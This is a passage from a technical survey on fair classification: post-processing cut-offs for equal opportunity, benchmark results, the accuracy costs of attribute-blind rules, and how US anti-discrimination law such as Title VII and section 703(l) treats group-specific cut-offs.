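Chzhen and colleagues also don't say how much data is enough. They explain that the speed of convergence depends on how fast one can learn the scores, which varies a lot between problems. The theorem concerns averages over all the samples a lender might have drawn, so an unlucky lender can end up with a larger gap.

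### Tests on five datasets

Chzhen and colleagues tested the method on five public datasets common in fairness research: Arrhythmia (medical records on irregular heartbeat), COMPAS (reoffending), Adult (incomes from a US census), German (credit) and Drug (drug use). They applied it to five kinds of model and measured accuracy and the equal-opportunity gap. Adult comes with a fixed split into training and test data. For the other four datasets, they trained on 70% of the people, tested on the rest and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

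They compared it with two main alternatives. The method of Hardt and colleagues also sets a separate cut-off for each group after training. A 2018 method by Donini and coauthors instead imposes an approximate equal-opportunity constraint while training a support vector machine, a classifier that maximizes the margin between the two labels. The table shows accuracy followed by the gap.

| Dataset | Random forest alone | Forest with Hardt method | Forest with plug-in method | Donini method |
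|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.83, 0.09 | 0.79, 0.07 | 0.81, 0.03 | 0.79, 0.03 |
| COMPAS | 0.77, 0.11 | 0.76, 0.07 | 0.76, 0.04 | 0.73, 0.05 |
| Adult | 0.86, 0.12 | 0.83, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.03 | 0.81, 0.01 |
| German | 0.78, 0.09 | 0.76, 0.06 | 0.77, 0.02 | 0.73, 0.05 |
| Drug | 0.86, 0.29 | 0.82, 0.09 | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.80, 0.07 |

The plug-in method removed most of the gap on every dataset. On Adult, it cut the gap from 12 points to 3 and lowered accuracy by one point. On Drug, where the original gap was largest, it cut the gap from 29 points to 4 and lowered accuracy by three points.

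The plug-in method's advantage over Donini's comes mostly from the forest. When Chzhen and colleagues applied the plug-in method to a support vector machine, it matched Donini's accuracy on the German dataset and was one or two points less accurate on the other four, and the two methods' gaps were within two points of each other. The plug-in method's main advantage is that it works with any model that outputs probabilities, including forests, which Donini's method cannot easily handle.

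The advantage over the Hardt method is harder to explain, since both methods estimate the same ideal rule from the same scores. With a linear support vector machine on COMPAS, the Hardt method widened the gap from 0.15 to 0.21. This looks more like noise or an implementation detail than a fault in the rule. Some of the test sets are very small. The German dataset has only 1,000 people, with 300 in each test set, and the gap depends on the positives in the smaller group.

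The main tests also break the theorem's condition that the unlabelled sample be independent of the data used to estimate the scores. Chzhen and colleagues used the same people for both steps because they had no unlabelled data and splitting such small datasets would have made the scores worse. They concede that reusing the data is "not directly justified by our theoretical results", but argue informally that the two steps estimate separate things. The first estimates how outcomes depend on features and group, and the second estimates how common each combination of features and group is. This argument is weakest for flexible models. A forest tends to give more extreme scores to people it trained on than to new people, so cut-offs that suit the training sample may not suit new applicants.

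In a smaller experiment, Chzhen and colleagues did keep the samples apart. They trained forests on a tenth of COMPAS and of Adult, then added more and more unlabelled data, which improved both accuracy and fairness. With eight tenths of the data as the unlabelled sample, accuracy reached 0.71 on COMPAS and 0.80 on Adult, and the gaps fell to 0.05 and 0.04. The gaps are nearly as small as in the main tests, but accuracy is five points lower on both datasets. This suggests that unlabelled data can largely fix the cut-offs but can't do much to replace the labelled outcomes needed to learn good scores.

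### Guarantees for a finite sample

A lender would like to know how large the gap could be with the data it has. Khurana, Ravichandran and colleagues (2021) partly addressed this in *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms*, for the older plug-in method of Menon and Williamson, which allows a partial gap. They proved that the method is consistent and gave a sample size that keeps its losses below a chosen level. But that sample size depends on the number of people needed to learn the scores, which a lender doesn't know.

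In Hou and Zhang's method, the lender chooses a tolerated gap $\alpha$ and a failure probability $\delta$, for example 10 points and 5%. The method then produces a rule whose true gap is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the quality of the scores or the distribution of the data.

It does so by measuring the gap on a separate labelled sample. After estimating the scores on one part of the data, the lender counts what share of the actual repayers in each group of this sample the rule approves. Bad scores make the rule less accurate, but they do not distort this count. The lender then picks the smallest multiplier that brings the measured gap down to $\alpha$ minus a safety margin for sampling error. This step needs outcomes, whereas the same step in Chzhen and colleagues' method needs only features and groups.

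The theoretical safety margin is very large. At a failure probability of 5%, it is about $189/\sqrt{n_a}+189/\sqrt{n_b}$, where $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of repayers from each group in the second sample. The guarantee applies only if $\alpha$ is at least twice the margin, so a lender who tolerates a gap of 10 percentage points would need about 57 million repayers from each group. Hou and Zhang say they did not look for the smallest possible margin, and they use a much smaller one in their experiments.

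With the smaller margin the guarantee no longer strictly holds, but on the Adult dataset the method still controlled the gap better than a plug-in rule by Zeng and colleagues. Hou and Zhang ran the experiment 100 times, with 16,000 people for training and 16,000 for setting the cut-offs, and aimed for a gap of at most 4 points with both methods. Their method's gap averaged 2.7 points and stayed below 6.0 in 95% of the runs, while the plug-in rule's averaged 5.8 points and reached 11.5 at the 95th percentile. The error rates were almost identical, at 15.1% and 15.0%. A real lender could therefore still exceed its target by a couple of points, although some of the excess is probably noise from measuring the gap on a limited test set.

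Hou and Zhang also bound the excess risk, meaning how much more often the learned rule errs than the best rule with the same tolerated gap. When the classifier can use the sensitive attribute, the bound has one part from estimating the scores, which shrinks at the same rate as in ordinary classification, and another from setting the cut-offs, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. They prove that no method with the same fairness guarantee can avoid the first part, and they conjecture that the second is unavoidable too. Fairness therefore makes learning only a little harder in this setting. Without the attribute, the excess risk can be much larger.

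### More groups and more decisions

Chzhen and colleagues consider one sensitive attribute with two values, two possible decisions and a gap of exactly zero. Later papers relax each of these restrictions.

With several sensitive attributes, one first has to decide which groups to compare. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of older women, older men, younger women and younger men as applicants, and approves all the older women and younger men but nobody else. Half of the women and half of the men get a loan, as do half of the older and half of the younger applicants, so checking sex and age separately would show no disparity. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* therefore treats every combination as its own group and compares each with the whole population. The best rule again has a simple form, with a multiplier for each group. But the number of groups grows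 quickly. Two sexes, four racial groups and three age bands make 24, and the lender has to estimate a rate for each, with the least data for the rarest combination.

A cut-off on a single score is not enough when there are more than two possible decisions, such as refusing a loan, granting a small one or granting a large one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derive the best fair rule for this case. It adds a correction to the estimated probability of each class and picks the class with the highest total. Under demographic parity, if the group is known, the correction is a fixed bonus or penalty for each pair of class and group, so three classes and four groups need twelve corrections. With two classes, the rule reduces to the familiar cut-offs. Zhang and colleagues also derive a smoothed version that chooses a class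 at random but favours those with higher totals, which makes the corrections easier to compute. Their formula covers known groups, but the two algorithms they base on it are group-blind.

Other work changes the fairness target. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) estimates group cut-offs after training for any tolerated gap, so a lender can change the gap it tolerates without retraining the model. If the gap is already small enough, the cut-offs don't change. Jiang and Dobriban meet several fairness measures at once by first choosing target rates of correct and mistaken approvals for each group. They then choose randomly among cut-offs to reach those targets while changing as few decisions as possible.

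*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) studies sufficiency, which requires that the share of approved people who would repay be the same in every group, and likewise for refused people. Even when scores are accurate within each group, turning them into yes-or-no decisions can violate sufficiency. The paper gives an exact method for restoring it with the smallest loss, using only the scores and each person's group. With more than two groups, however, a rule that satisfies sufficiency exactly may not exist.

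### A larger and fairer comparison

The five datasets in the 2019 study are a weak basis for ranking methods. Cruz and Hardt chose not to use two of them. COMPAS has measurement biases, and some of its features leak information about the outcome. German dates from 1973 to 1975, and errors in its encoding make it impossible to recover each person's sex. Adult has only 49,000 rows, while a newer census dataset for the same task has 1.6 million.

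Cruz and Hardt also identify two mistakes that researchers often make when comparing fairness methods. The first is to apply the methods to different underlying models, so that one method can score better only because its model is better. Comparing a fair forest with Donini's support vector machine has this problem. The second is to compare a method that allows a small gap between groups with group cut-offs that allow none, which makes the cut-offs look less accurate than they could be if they allowed the same gap.

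To correct the first mistake, the researchers use a procedure they call unprocessing. They take a model trained for fairness and give each group the cut-off that makes the model most accurate, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's scores are. They can then apply fair cut-offs to the same scores and see whether the original fairness method achieved anything more. To correct the second mistake, they wrote a linear program that finds the best group-specific rule for any tolerated violation of equalized odds.

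The benchmark behind the earlier result used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey: income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment. Each has between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows. For each task, Cruz and Hardt trained every combination of learning algorithm and fairness method 50 times, with randomly chosen settings. They did this with four racial groups, then again with only the two largest. They also used a survey of medical spending with about 49,000 people. They chose the most accurate model and its cut-offs on one part of the data and compared the results on another.

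Training for fairness sometimes helped. On three of the five main tasks, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores, and replacing its decisions with group cut-offs gave the best results. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods sometimes learn better scores because they use more computing power. The penalty method of Agarwal and colleagues took at least ten times as long as ordinary training, while finding the cut-offs usually took a few seconds once the scores were ready.

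Using only two groups makes the problem much easier. On the income task, the most accurate model violated equalized odds by 0.38 with four racial groups but by only 0.16 with two. On two other tasks, the two-group violation was below 0.01, so there was almost nothing to correct. Chzhen and colleagues used two groups in every test, so the small gaps that remained may be larger when the population is divided more finely.

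The benchmark supports the 2019 study's general recipe of learning the best possible scores and then setting a cut-off for each group. It does not test how Chzhen and colleagues set the cut-offs, because Cruz and Hardt set theirs using people with known outcomes and aimed for equalized odds. The results from the medical survey were also much noisier than the others. Models trained on the survey data may have scores further from the true probabilities, and Cruz and Hardt call for more work on when group cut-offs stop being the best choice.

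### Permission to use the attribute

Chzhen and colleagues acknowledge that, according to many authors, using the sensitive attribute at decision time "may not be permitted in several practical scenarios". In an appendix they adapt their method to work without the attribute, but they do not prove that this version is consistent. Khurana and colleagues, who worked at the credit-card company American Express, describe access to the attribute at decision time as "often not permitted".

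## What is lost when the classifier cannot see the attribute

A lender that may not use the sensitive attribute at decision time needs a blind rule $g(x)$, one that depends on the features alone. Group-aware rules include those that ignore the attribute, so the best blind rule cannot make fewer errors than the best aware rule under the same fairness constraint. The number of extra errors ranges from almost none to enough to make the classifier useless. It depends largely on how well the features predict the group, because the best blind rule works by inferring the group from them.

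### The best blind rule

When the lender knows the group, approving a person changes the sum of errors and penalty by $1-2\eta(x,s)+\lambda w(s)$, and the lender approves everyone for whom this is negative. A blind lender has to treat everyone with features $x$ alike, so only the average of this quantity over those people counts. The average of the group-specific scores is $\eta(x)$, the score computed without the group. The average of $w$ depends on how likely a person with these features is to belong to each group. Under demographic parity, the lender should therefore approve when

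$$\eta(x) > \frac12+\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{P(A\mid x)}{p_a}-\frac{P(B\mid x)}{p_b}\right).$$

In Menon and Williamson's general formula, the cut-off for a given $\lambda$ is an average of the two aware cut-offs, weighted by the applicant's probability of belonging to each group. Suppose the aware cut-offs are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With the same $\lambda$, a blind lender would apply a cut-off of 0.55 to an applicant who is 75% likely to belong to A.

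For equal opportunity, Hou and Zhang derive the condition

$$\eta(x) > \frac{1}{2-\lambda\left(\dfrac{P(A\mid x,Y=1)}{q_a}-\dfrac{P(B\mid x,Y=1)}{q_b}\right)},$$

where $q_a$ and $q_b$ are again the shares of all applicants who belong to each group and would repay. They point out that the sign of the bracket is the best guess of a repayer's group when mistakes about either group count equally, and that its size reflects how confident the guess is. An applicant whose features strongly suggest group A faces a much higher cut-off, and one whose features are ambiguous faces a cut-off near 1/2.

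The lender can lose accuracy in two ways. If the same features predict different outcomes in the two groups, $\eta(x)$ is a less accurate prediction than $\eta(x,s)$, with or without a fairness constraint. The lender also applies the fairness correction partly to the wrong people, because it relies on a guess of each applicant's group instead of the actual group.

### Two groups with only the score visible

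In the two-group example, scores run evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. Suppose the lender now sees only the score. The score is equally accurate for both groups, so without a fairness constraint, hiding the group does not raise the error rate, and a cut-off of 0.5 is still wrong 26.9% of the time.

Equal opportunity is harder. Any applicant who scores below 0.8 has a 4/9 chance of belonging to A and a 5/9 chance of belonging to B, while an applicant who scores above 0.8 must belong to A. With $q_a = 0.25$ and $q_b = 0.2$, the bracket in the formula is −1 below 0.8 and 4 above it, so the cut-off is $1/(2+\lambda)$ for low scorers and $1/(2-4\lambda)$ for high scorers. The two groups' true positive rates are equal at $\lambda \approx 0.212$, where these cut-offs are 0.452 and 0.869.

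| Rule | Applicants approved | Repayers approved in A | Repayers approved in B | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.5 and above | 75% | 60.9% | 26.9% |
| Best aware rule | A from 5/9, B from 4/9 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 27.2% |
| Best blind rule | 0.452 to 0.8, and 0.869 and above | 68.1% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Best blind rule that respects the order of scores | Nobody | 0% | 0% | 45.0% |

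The best blind rule approves an applicant who scores 0.46 and refuses one who scores 0.85. Only group A has applicants above 0.8, so refusing them is the only way to lower A's approval rate without changing B's. Requiring equal opportunity adds 2.6 percentage points of error when the lender cannot see the group, about seven times as much as when it can.

Most of that comes from the last part of the correction. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the lender at first only lowers the common cut-off, from 0.5 to about 0.457. This narrows the gap from 14 points to 12 and adds 0.2 points of error. To close the rest, the lender has to start refusing people just above 0.8, who are very likely to repay, which adds another 2.4 points of error. A blind lender therefore has much more to gain than an aware one from tolerating a gap.

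Guessing each applicant's group and then applying the aware cut-offs would not work. Everyone below 0.8 is more likely to come from B, so they would all get B's cut-off of 4/9, and the gap would still be 11 points. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure for numerical predictions under demographic parity.

The last row of the table shows what happens if the lender never gives a lower score a better chance of approval than a higher one. Any single cut-off between 0 and 1 approves a larger share of A's repayers than of B's. The only rules of this kind that equalize the two shares give every applicant the same chance of approval, and the best of these rejects everyone.

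### Hair length and university admissions

Lipton and colleagues examined how blind methods affect accuracy and individual people. Their main theorem concerns gaps in overall approval rates. They proved that if a blind rule approves the same share of each group as the best aware rule, the blind rule is less accurate unless the two make the same decisions.

The proof uses the fact that the best aware rule approves the highest scorers in each group. Any other rule that approves the same share of each group must therefore replace some of them with an equal number of lower scorers from that group. In the example, the best blind rule approves 47.9% of group A. An aware lender with the same approval rate would accept everyone in A who scores above 0.521. The blind lender instead accepts those who score between 0.452 and 0.521 and rejects those between 0.8 and 0.869, and this swap alone adds 2.4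 points of error.

Lipton and colleagues then ran a blind method by Zafar and coauthors on their artificial hiring data, in which past hiring depended only on work experience and men had more of it. The data included one other feature, hair length, and women had longer hair on average. The method raised women's hiring rate to slightly more than men's by favouring long hair. As a result, it rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience, whom the old practice would have hired, and hired several long-haired men with too little experience.

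The method could infer sex only from hair length and experience. For a more realistic test, Lipton and colleagues used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Faculty had admitted men and women at rates within one percentage point of each other, so the researchers introduced a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women to rejections. The remaining features, such as country, interests and test scores, were only weak predictors of gender. A model trained on them rated a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

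They trained an ordinary model and the blind method on half of the data and compared the two models' decisions on the other half. The blind method rejected 43 applicants whom the ordinary model had admitted. Of these, 38 were men and 5 were women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. Many of the applicants it newly admitted were men whose other features resembled those of women. The correction mostly shifted decisions in the intended direction, but it harmed a few of the women it was supposed to help and admitted many men whom the injected bias had never affected.

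The loss of accuracy was small at first. The ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men, and the blind method raised this to 77.6%. Group-specific cut-offs reached 78.3% with the same accuracy. But the blind method could not raise the ratio any further, while the cut-offs reached about 100% with less than one percentage point of additional error. Part of this limit comes from the particular method, which replaces the fairness constraint with an approximation that is easier to optimize, so the best blind rule might have done better.

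The same caution applies to their tests on five public datasets. On four of them, group cut-offs made approval rates nearly equal with the same accuracy as the blind method, which made the rates nearly equal on only one. On the fifth, a dataset of incomes, the blind method left women's rate at 29% of men's, slightly worse than an ordinary classifier, and group cut-offs raised it to 53%. On data about credit-card default, the blind method lowered both accuracy and fairness, which would not happen if it had found the best blind rule.

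Lipton and colleagues describe some harms besides lost accuracy. With separate cut-offs, a lender can see how much the rule favours each group. In a blind method, the corresponding setting is the strength of a penalty during training, which is hard for a policymaker to interpret. The penalty also distorts the scores, so they no longer estimate each applicant's chance of repaying.

### Why the ranking has to break

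Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023) later proved, in *Fair Learning with Wasserstein Barycenters for Non-Decomposable Performance Measures*, that the best blind classifier under demographic parity sets each person's cut-off by how likely they are to belong to each group. These effects therefore come from blindness itself, and a better algorithm would not remove the hair-length effect.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, extended the analysis to numerical predictions, such as a salary or a credit score. They showed that the best fair prediction depends on only two quantities, the ordinary prediction and how strongly the person's features indicate one group or the other. Changing a prediction by a given amount does more for fairness when the person's features clearly indicate a group. The best rule therefore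 concentrates its corrections on people who look most typical of either group, including those who actually belong to the other one.

Divol and Gaucher also proved that any blind prediction that satisfies demographic parity, even an inaccurate one, fails to preserve the order of the ordinary predictions within at least one group. This holds when the ordinary predictions violate demographic parity and no one's features reveal their group with certainty.

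If ordinary predictions are distributed differently in groups A and B, a fair rule that cannot see the attribute cannot preserve their order within both groups. If it did, a person at the 70th percentile of A's ordinary predictions would also be at the 70th percentile of A's fair predictions. Fair predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so the same value would be at the 70th percentile in B as well. Someone in B with the same features would receive that value, and would therefore be at the 70th percentile of B's ordinary predictions. This would hold for every set of features, so the ordinary predictions would have the same distribution in both groups, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. The argument does not apply to an aware rule, because it can give two people with the same features different predictions if they belong to different groups.

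The proof of the main result starts from an earlier lemma that also explains why a blind rule loses so much in the lending example. Suppose we pair as many applicants from A as possible with applicants from B who have the same features. A blind rule treats both members of a pair alike, so any gap in approval rates must come from the unpaired applicants. With 100 applicants in each group, 80 pairs form, all below a score of 0.8. That leaves 20 people from A, all above 0.8, and 20 from B, spread evenly below it. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same number from each of these leftover sets.

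If the lender approves about 43% of the range below 0.8, it can approve only 43% of the people above 0.8. With these shares, which are the best possible, the rule approves scores from 0.454 to 0.8 and from 0.914 upwards, and it errs 31.2% of the time. With the attribute, the error rate under demographic parity is 27.2%.

Blindness also makes a fair score harder to reuse. A lender that knows each applicant's group can compute one fair score per applicant and, when the cost of a bad loan changes, get the best fair decisions by moving the cut-off. Divol and Gaucher show that a blind lender can do this only if every applicant the best fair rule refuses when bad loans cost little is also refused when they cost more. Ordinary classifiers always meet this condition, but the best blind fair classifiers sometimes violate it. The lender then needs a new fair rule whenever its costs change.

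### The blind version of the 2019 method

Chzhen and colleagues proposed a blind version of their plug-in method in an appendix. Their formula approves an applicant when

$$1 \le 2\eta(x)+\theta\left(\frac{\eta(x,b)}{E[\eta(X,b)]}-\frac{\eta(x,a)}{E[\eta(X,a)]}\right),$$

where both averages run over all applicants. This is wrong in general. To find the share of repayers in group A, one has to average A's scores over the features of people in A. The derivation averages them over the features of everyone. The two agree if features and group are independent, but then the features contain no proxies and the lender could learn nothing about anyone's group. In the cases that matter, the independence assumption fails.

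The correct bracket is

$$\frac{P(B\mid x)\,\eta(x,b)}{q_b}-\frac{P(A\mid x)\,\eta(x,a)}{q_a}.$$

The appendix formula omits the probabilities of belonging to each group, which are the terms that estimate an applicant's group. In the lending example, a given score means the same chance of repayment in both groups, so $\eta(x,a)$ and $\eta(x,b)$ are equal wherever both groups have members. If we also set $\eta(x,b)$ equal to $\eta(x,a)$ for scores above 0.8, the two fractions cancel for every applicant. The formula then makes no correction for any value of $\theta$, and the 14-point gap remains. The equation that should determine $\theta$ holds for every value of $\theta$, so checking it would not uncover the problem.

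Chzhen and colleagues note that one advantage of the blind version is that the unlabelled data need not record anyone's group. A corrected version could keep this advantage if the lender learned the group probabilities from the labelled data, which do record the group, and then applied them to the unlabelled applicants. This would require an additional model, and any errors in that model would distort the estimated gap.

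Despite the flaw, the blind version did well in their experiments. The table shows accuracy and then the equal-opportunity gap for random forests on the same five datasets.

| Dataset | Blind forest, no correction | Blind plug-in method | Aware plug-in method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.81, 0.08 | 0.80, 0.02 | 0.81, 0.03 |
| COMPAS | 0.76, 0.10 | 0.76, 0.04 | 0.76, 0.04 |
| Adult | 0.84, 0.11 | 0.84, 0.02 | 0.85, 0.03 |
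| German | 0.77, 0.07 | 0.76, 0.04 | 0.77, 0.02 |
| Drug | 0.85, 0.19 | 0.83, 0.06 | 0.83, 0.04 |

With forests, corrected classifiers that could not see the attribute were at most one percentage point less accurate than those that could, and the remaining gaps were similar. Removing the attribute without further correction narrowed the gaps much less, from 29 points to 19 on Drug and by only one or two points on the other datasets.

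Removing the attribute hurt the performance of simpler models more. With a linear support vector machine, accuracy on Adult fell from 0.79 with the attribute to 0.74 without it. On Drug, accuracy stayed at 0.78, but the remaining gap grew from 1 point to 12. This may be because a forest can infer group membership from combinations of features, while a linear model cannot.

The experiments measured the gaps using people's recorded groups, so the improvement on these test sets is real, but it is unclear why a wrong formula produced it. The correction may happen to shift decisions in the right direction when the same features predict different outcomes in the two groups, or the code may compute the averages differently from the printed formula. Either way, the experiments don't show that the correction would work on other data, and Chzhen and colleagues left open whether the blind version is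 consistent.

### Learning a blind rule from limited data

A blind lender is also likely to end up further from its best possible rule than a lender that sees the attribute, because it has to learn the group probabilities as well as the scores. Hou and Zhang measure this distance by the excess risk. They prove lower bounds on the excess risk of any method with a guarantee on the gap, for the hardest problems of a given kind.

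Let $\epsilon_Y$ be the smallest error with which anyone can learn the scores from $N$ people, and $\epsilon_S$ the same for the group probabilities. Both depend on the number of features and on how smoothly the probabilities change with them. Let $\gamma$ be larger when fewer applicants lie close to the cut-off, and let $\alpha$ be the gap the lender tolerates. Leaving out constant factors, the excess risk on the hardest problems is at least

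$$\text{aware: } \epsilon_Y^{1+\gamma}, \qquad \text{blind: } |\lambda|\min(N^{-1/2},\alpha)+\big(|\lambda|\,\epsilon_S\big)^{1+\gamma}+\big((1+|\lambda|)\,\epsilon_Y\big)^{1+\gamma}.$$

The bound for the blind classifier includes the error in guessing the group, and it scales every error by the fairness multiplier $\lambda$. This multiplier never exceeds 1 when the classifier has the attribute, but without it $\lambda$ can grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated gap, so halving $\alpha$ can double $\lambda$. This happens when the features reveal so little about the group that the lender has to reverse very confident decisions to change the gap at all. If the lender insists on a gap smaller than its data can reliably measure, the excess risk may stop shrinking, and the classifier is then of little use.

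These are worst cases, and a given lender may face a much easier problem. Hou and Zhang simulated a case in between. They gave each simulated person five features whose averages depended on both group and outcome. They trained on 1,000 people, set the cut-offs with another 1,000 and repeated the experiment 100 times. Because they had designed the data, they could also calculate the error of the best possible rule.

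| Tolerated gap | Best possible error, blind | Best possible error, aware | Error of learned rule, blind | Error of learned rule, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 26.3% | 16.1% | 31.2% | 18.3% |
| 0.14 | 23.5% | 15.7% | 28.6% | 17.5% |
| 0.20 | 21.7% | 15.5% | 25.3% | 17.0% |

Tightening the tolerated gap from 20 points to 8 adds 4.6 points to the best possible error of a blind rule but only 0.6 to that of an aware rule. At the tightest setting, the learned blind rule's error is also 4.9 points above its best possible error, compared with 2.2 points for the aware rule. Fairness accounts for only part of the difference between the rules. The blind rule is already six points worse at a tolerated gap of 20 points, probably in part because the same features predict different outcomes in the two simulated groups.

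On real data from the Adult census dataset, Hou and Zhang's method performed almost equally well whether it could see sex (the aware version) or not (the blind version). With a tolerated gap of 4 points between women and men, both versions erred 15.1% of the time, and the average gap was 2.8 points for the blind version and 2.7 for the aware one. With a tolerated gap of 10 points, both erred 15.0% of the time.

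One reason is that Adult's features reveal sex very well, since they include marital status and a field that lists many people as "husband" or "wife". Another is that making the classifier fairer adds little error on these data. Tightening the allowed gap from 10 points to 4 raised error by only about a tenth of a percentage point in either version, so there was little added error for blindness to magnify. Adult is among the most popular datasets in fairness research, and studies that rely on it will tend to make blindness look harmless.

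### When blindness is cheap and when it is costly

The simulation and the census data differ in how much the features reveal about the group, and we can vary this directly in the lending example. Suppose the lender also records a clue that is unrelated to repayment but indicates the right group for a certain share of applicants, regardless of their score. The best blind rule under equal opportunity then uses a different cut-off for each group the clue indicates.

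| Share of applicants for whom the clue is right | Errors of the best blind rule |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 29.4% |
| 70% | 28.7% |
| 80% | 27.9% |
| 90% | 27.4% |
| 100% (same as knowing the group) | 27.2% |

A clue to the attribute that is right for 90% of applicants recovers most of the lost accuracy. Generali Lince and colleagues make the more general point that when a noisy version of the attribute is added to the features, the best blind rule gets closer to the aware one as the noise shrinks. The blind rule does not change if the noisy version adds no information to the other features.

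How much is lost also depends on how the signs of group membership relate to the outcome. In the original example, the only sign that someone belongs to group A is a very high score, which is also the best sign that they will repay, so the lender can act on its guess about group only by refusing its safest customers. If the lender has a clue to group membership that is unrelated to repayment, it can change decisions near the cut-off instead, where each change adds few errors. When that clue is right for at least 80% of applicants, the best rule no longer refuses anyone with a score above 0.8.

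If the features contain no information about the group, a blind rule satisfies demographic parity automatically. If the group can be determined exactly from the features, the blind and aware rules are the same. Blindness reduces accuracy in the cases between these two, such as the lending example without a clue, where the features differ enough between groups to create a gap but don't identify the group well enough to close it with as little loss of accuracy as an aware rule.

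A rule with high accuracy can still treat individuals badly. With the clue that is right for 80% of applicants, the blind lender uses cut-offs of about 0.58 and 0.40. The fifth of group B with the misleading clue face the higher cut-off, which is stricter than the 0.5 they would have faced with no fairness correction. The correction improves the group's average but leaves members who look as if they belong to the other group worse off. Under the aware rule, everyone in B faces a cut-off of 4/9, or about 0.44.

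Lipton and colleagues warn that blind methods give practitioners a reason to add features that predict the protected attribute but not the outcome. The lender in the table could cut its error rate from 29.4% to 27.4% by recording one such feature. Its new rule would be close to the one it is not allowed to use, and the new rule might not be lawful either.

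## Laws that forbid deciding by group

In the two-group lending example, the most accurate rule under equal opportunity has a cut-off of 5/9 for group A and 4/9 for group B. Two applicants who both score 0.5 get opposite decisions only because one belongs to A and the other to B. If the groups are races or sexes, most anti-discrimination statutes in the United States and Europe forbid this, however good the lender's reasons.

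Out of 1,000 applicants, about 56 people from A score between the two cut-offs, so the lender refuses them a loan that it gives to people from B with the same scores. Only about half of them, those who score above 0.5, would have got the loan under a single cut-off. Whether an applicant would have got the loan that way may affect what a court awards them, but it usually doesn't decide whether the lender discriminated, because the court compares their treatment with another applicant's, not with the result under another rule.

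For the same reason, it doesn't help to close the gap only by lowering B's cut-off. A lender could keep A's cut-off at 0.5 and lower B's to 0.4, so that nobody loses a loan they would have received under the single cut-off. But it would still refuse 50 people from A with scores between 0.4 and 0.5 while approving people from B with those scores.

### Disparate treatment in US employment law

Disparate treatment is the US term for treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact refers to neutral practices that burden one group more without enough justification. The Supreme Court developed the concept of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and it later influenced EU law, as *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) recounts.

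The main US statute on discrimination at work is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces. A claim of disparate treatment under Title VII requires that the defendant treated an individual worse in a matter such as hiring, pay or dismissal because of that person's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The defendant must be an employer with at least 15 employees, an employment agency or a union.

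Suppose the score is now the probability that an applicant would do a job well, and an employer hires with the two cut-offs. The rejected applicant from group A can prove the second and third elements from the employer's own code, because changing the applicant's group while keeping the same score turns the rejection into an offer. The employer can't defend itself by saying that the score mattered too, because since 1991 the law has required only that race or sex be "a motivating factor".

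An employer can commit disparate treatment, which lawyers often call "intentional discrimination", without any hostility, as long as it uses the characteristic on purpose. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might have. The Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination despite its protective aim, because the policy explicitly sorted workers by sex. A group-specific cut-off also explicitly sorts people by group.

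The usual defences don't help either. An employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that the business needs it, but Title VII rules out that defence for intentional discrimination. Its exception for jobs that genuinely require a certain sex, religion or national origin does not cover race. The employer also can't argue that Title VII required it to even out the numbers, because under section 703(j) nothing in the statute requires preferential treatment because of a percentage imbalance in the workforce.

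The same rule applies if A is the majority. Some federal appeals courts demanded extra evidence from white, male or heterosexual plaintiffs until the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that practice in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025).

Using the attribute to compute the score, and not just to choose the cut-off, can also be unlawful, even if it improves the predictions. The Los Angeles water department once made its female employees pay about 15% more into the pension fund than men, because women live longer on average. The generalization was true, but the Supreme Court ruled against the department in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), because Title VII protects individuals and many women die younger than the average man. A group-aware classifier can therefore give people in both groups a reason to complain, since someone in B may have a lower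 score than a person in A with identical features, and someone in A faces a higher cut-off.

Lipton and colleagues use "treatment disparity" for the technical fact that a classifier's output depends on the group, and keep "disparate treatment" for the legal wrong. Disparate treatment is illegal by definition, but lawyers debate how much treatment disparity is illegal. That debate matters most for subtle uses of the attribute. It matters less for obvious uses such as separate cut-offs by race in hiring, which Congress has explicitly banned.

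### Section 703(l) and race-norming

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 added section 703(l) to Title VII. It forbids employers and employment agencies to change applicants' results on employment-related tests, or to "use different cutoff scores", because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. According to the notes in the U.S. Code (2011), the section took effect on 21 November 1991.

Congress was reacting to a practice known as race-norming. About 30 state employment agencies gave job seekers the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test of basic cognitive, motor and numerical skills taken by some 600,000 people a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*. In 1981 the US Labor Department devised a new way to report the results that ranked each applicant only against others from the same group, so that employers would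 hire more Black and Latino applicants. The agencies then referred people to employers in order of percentile.

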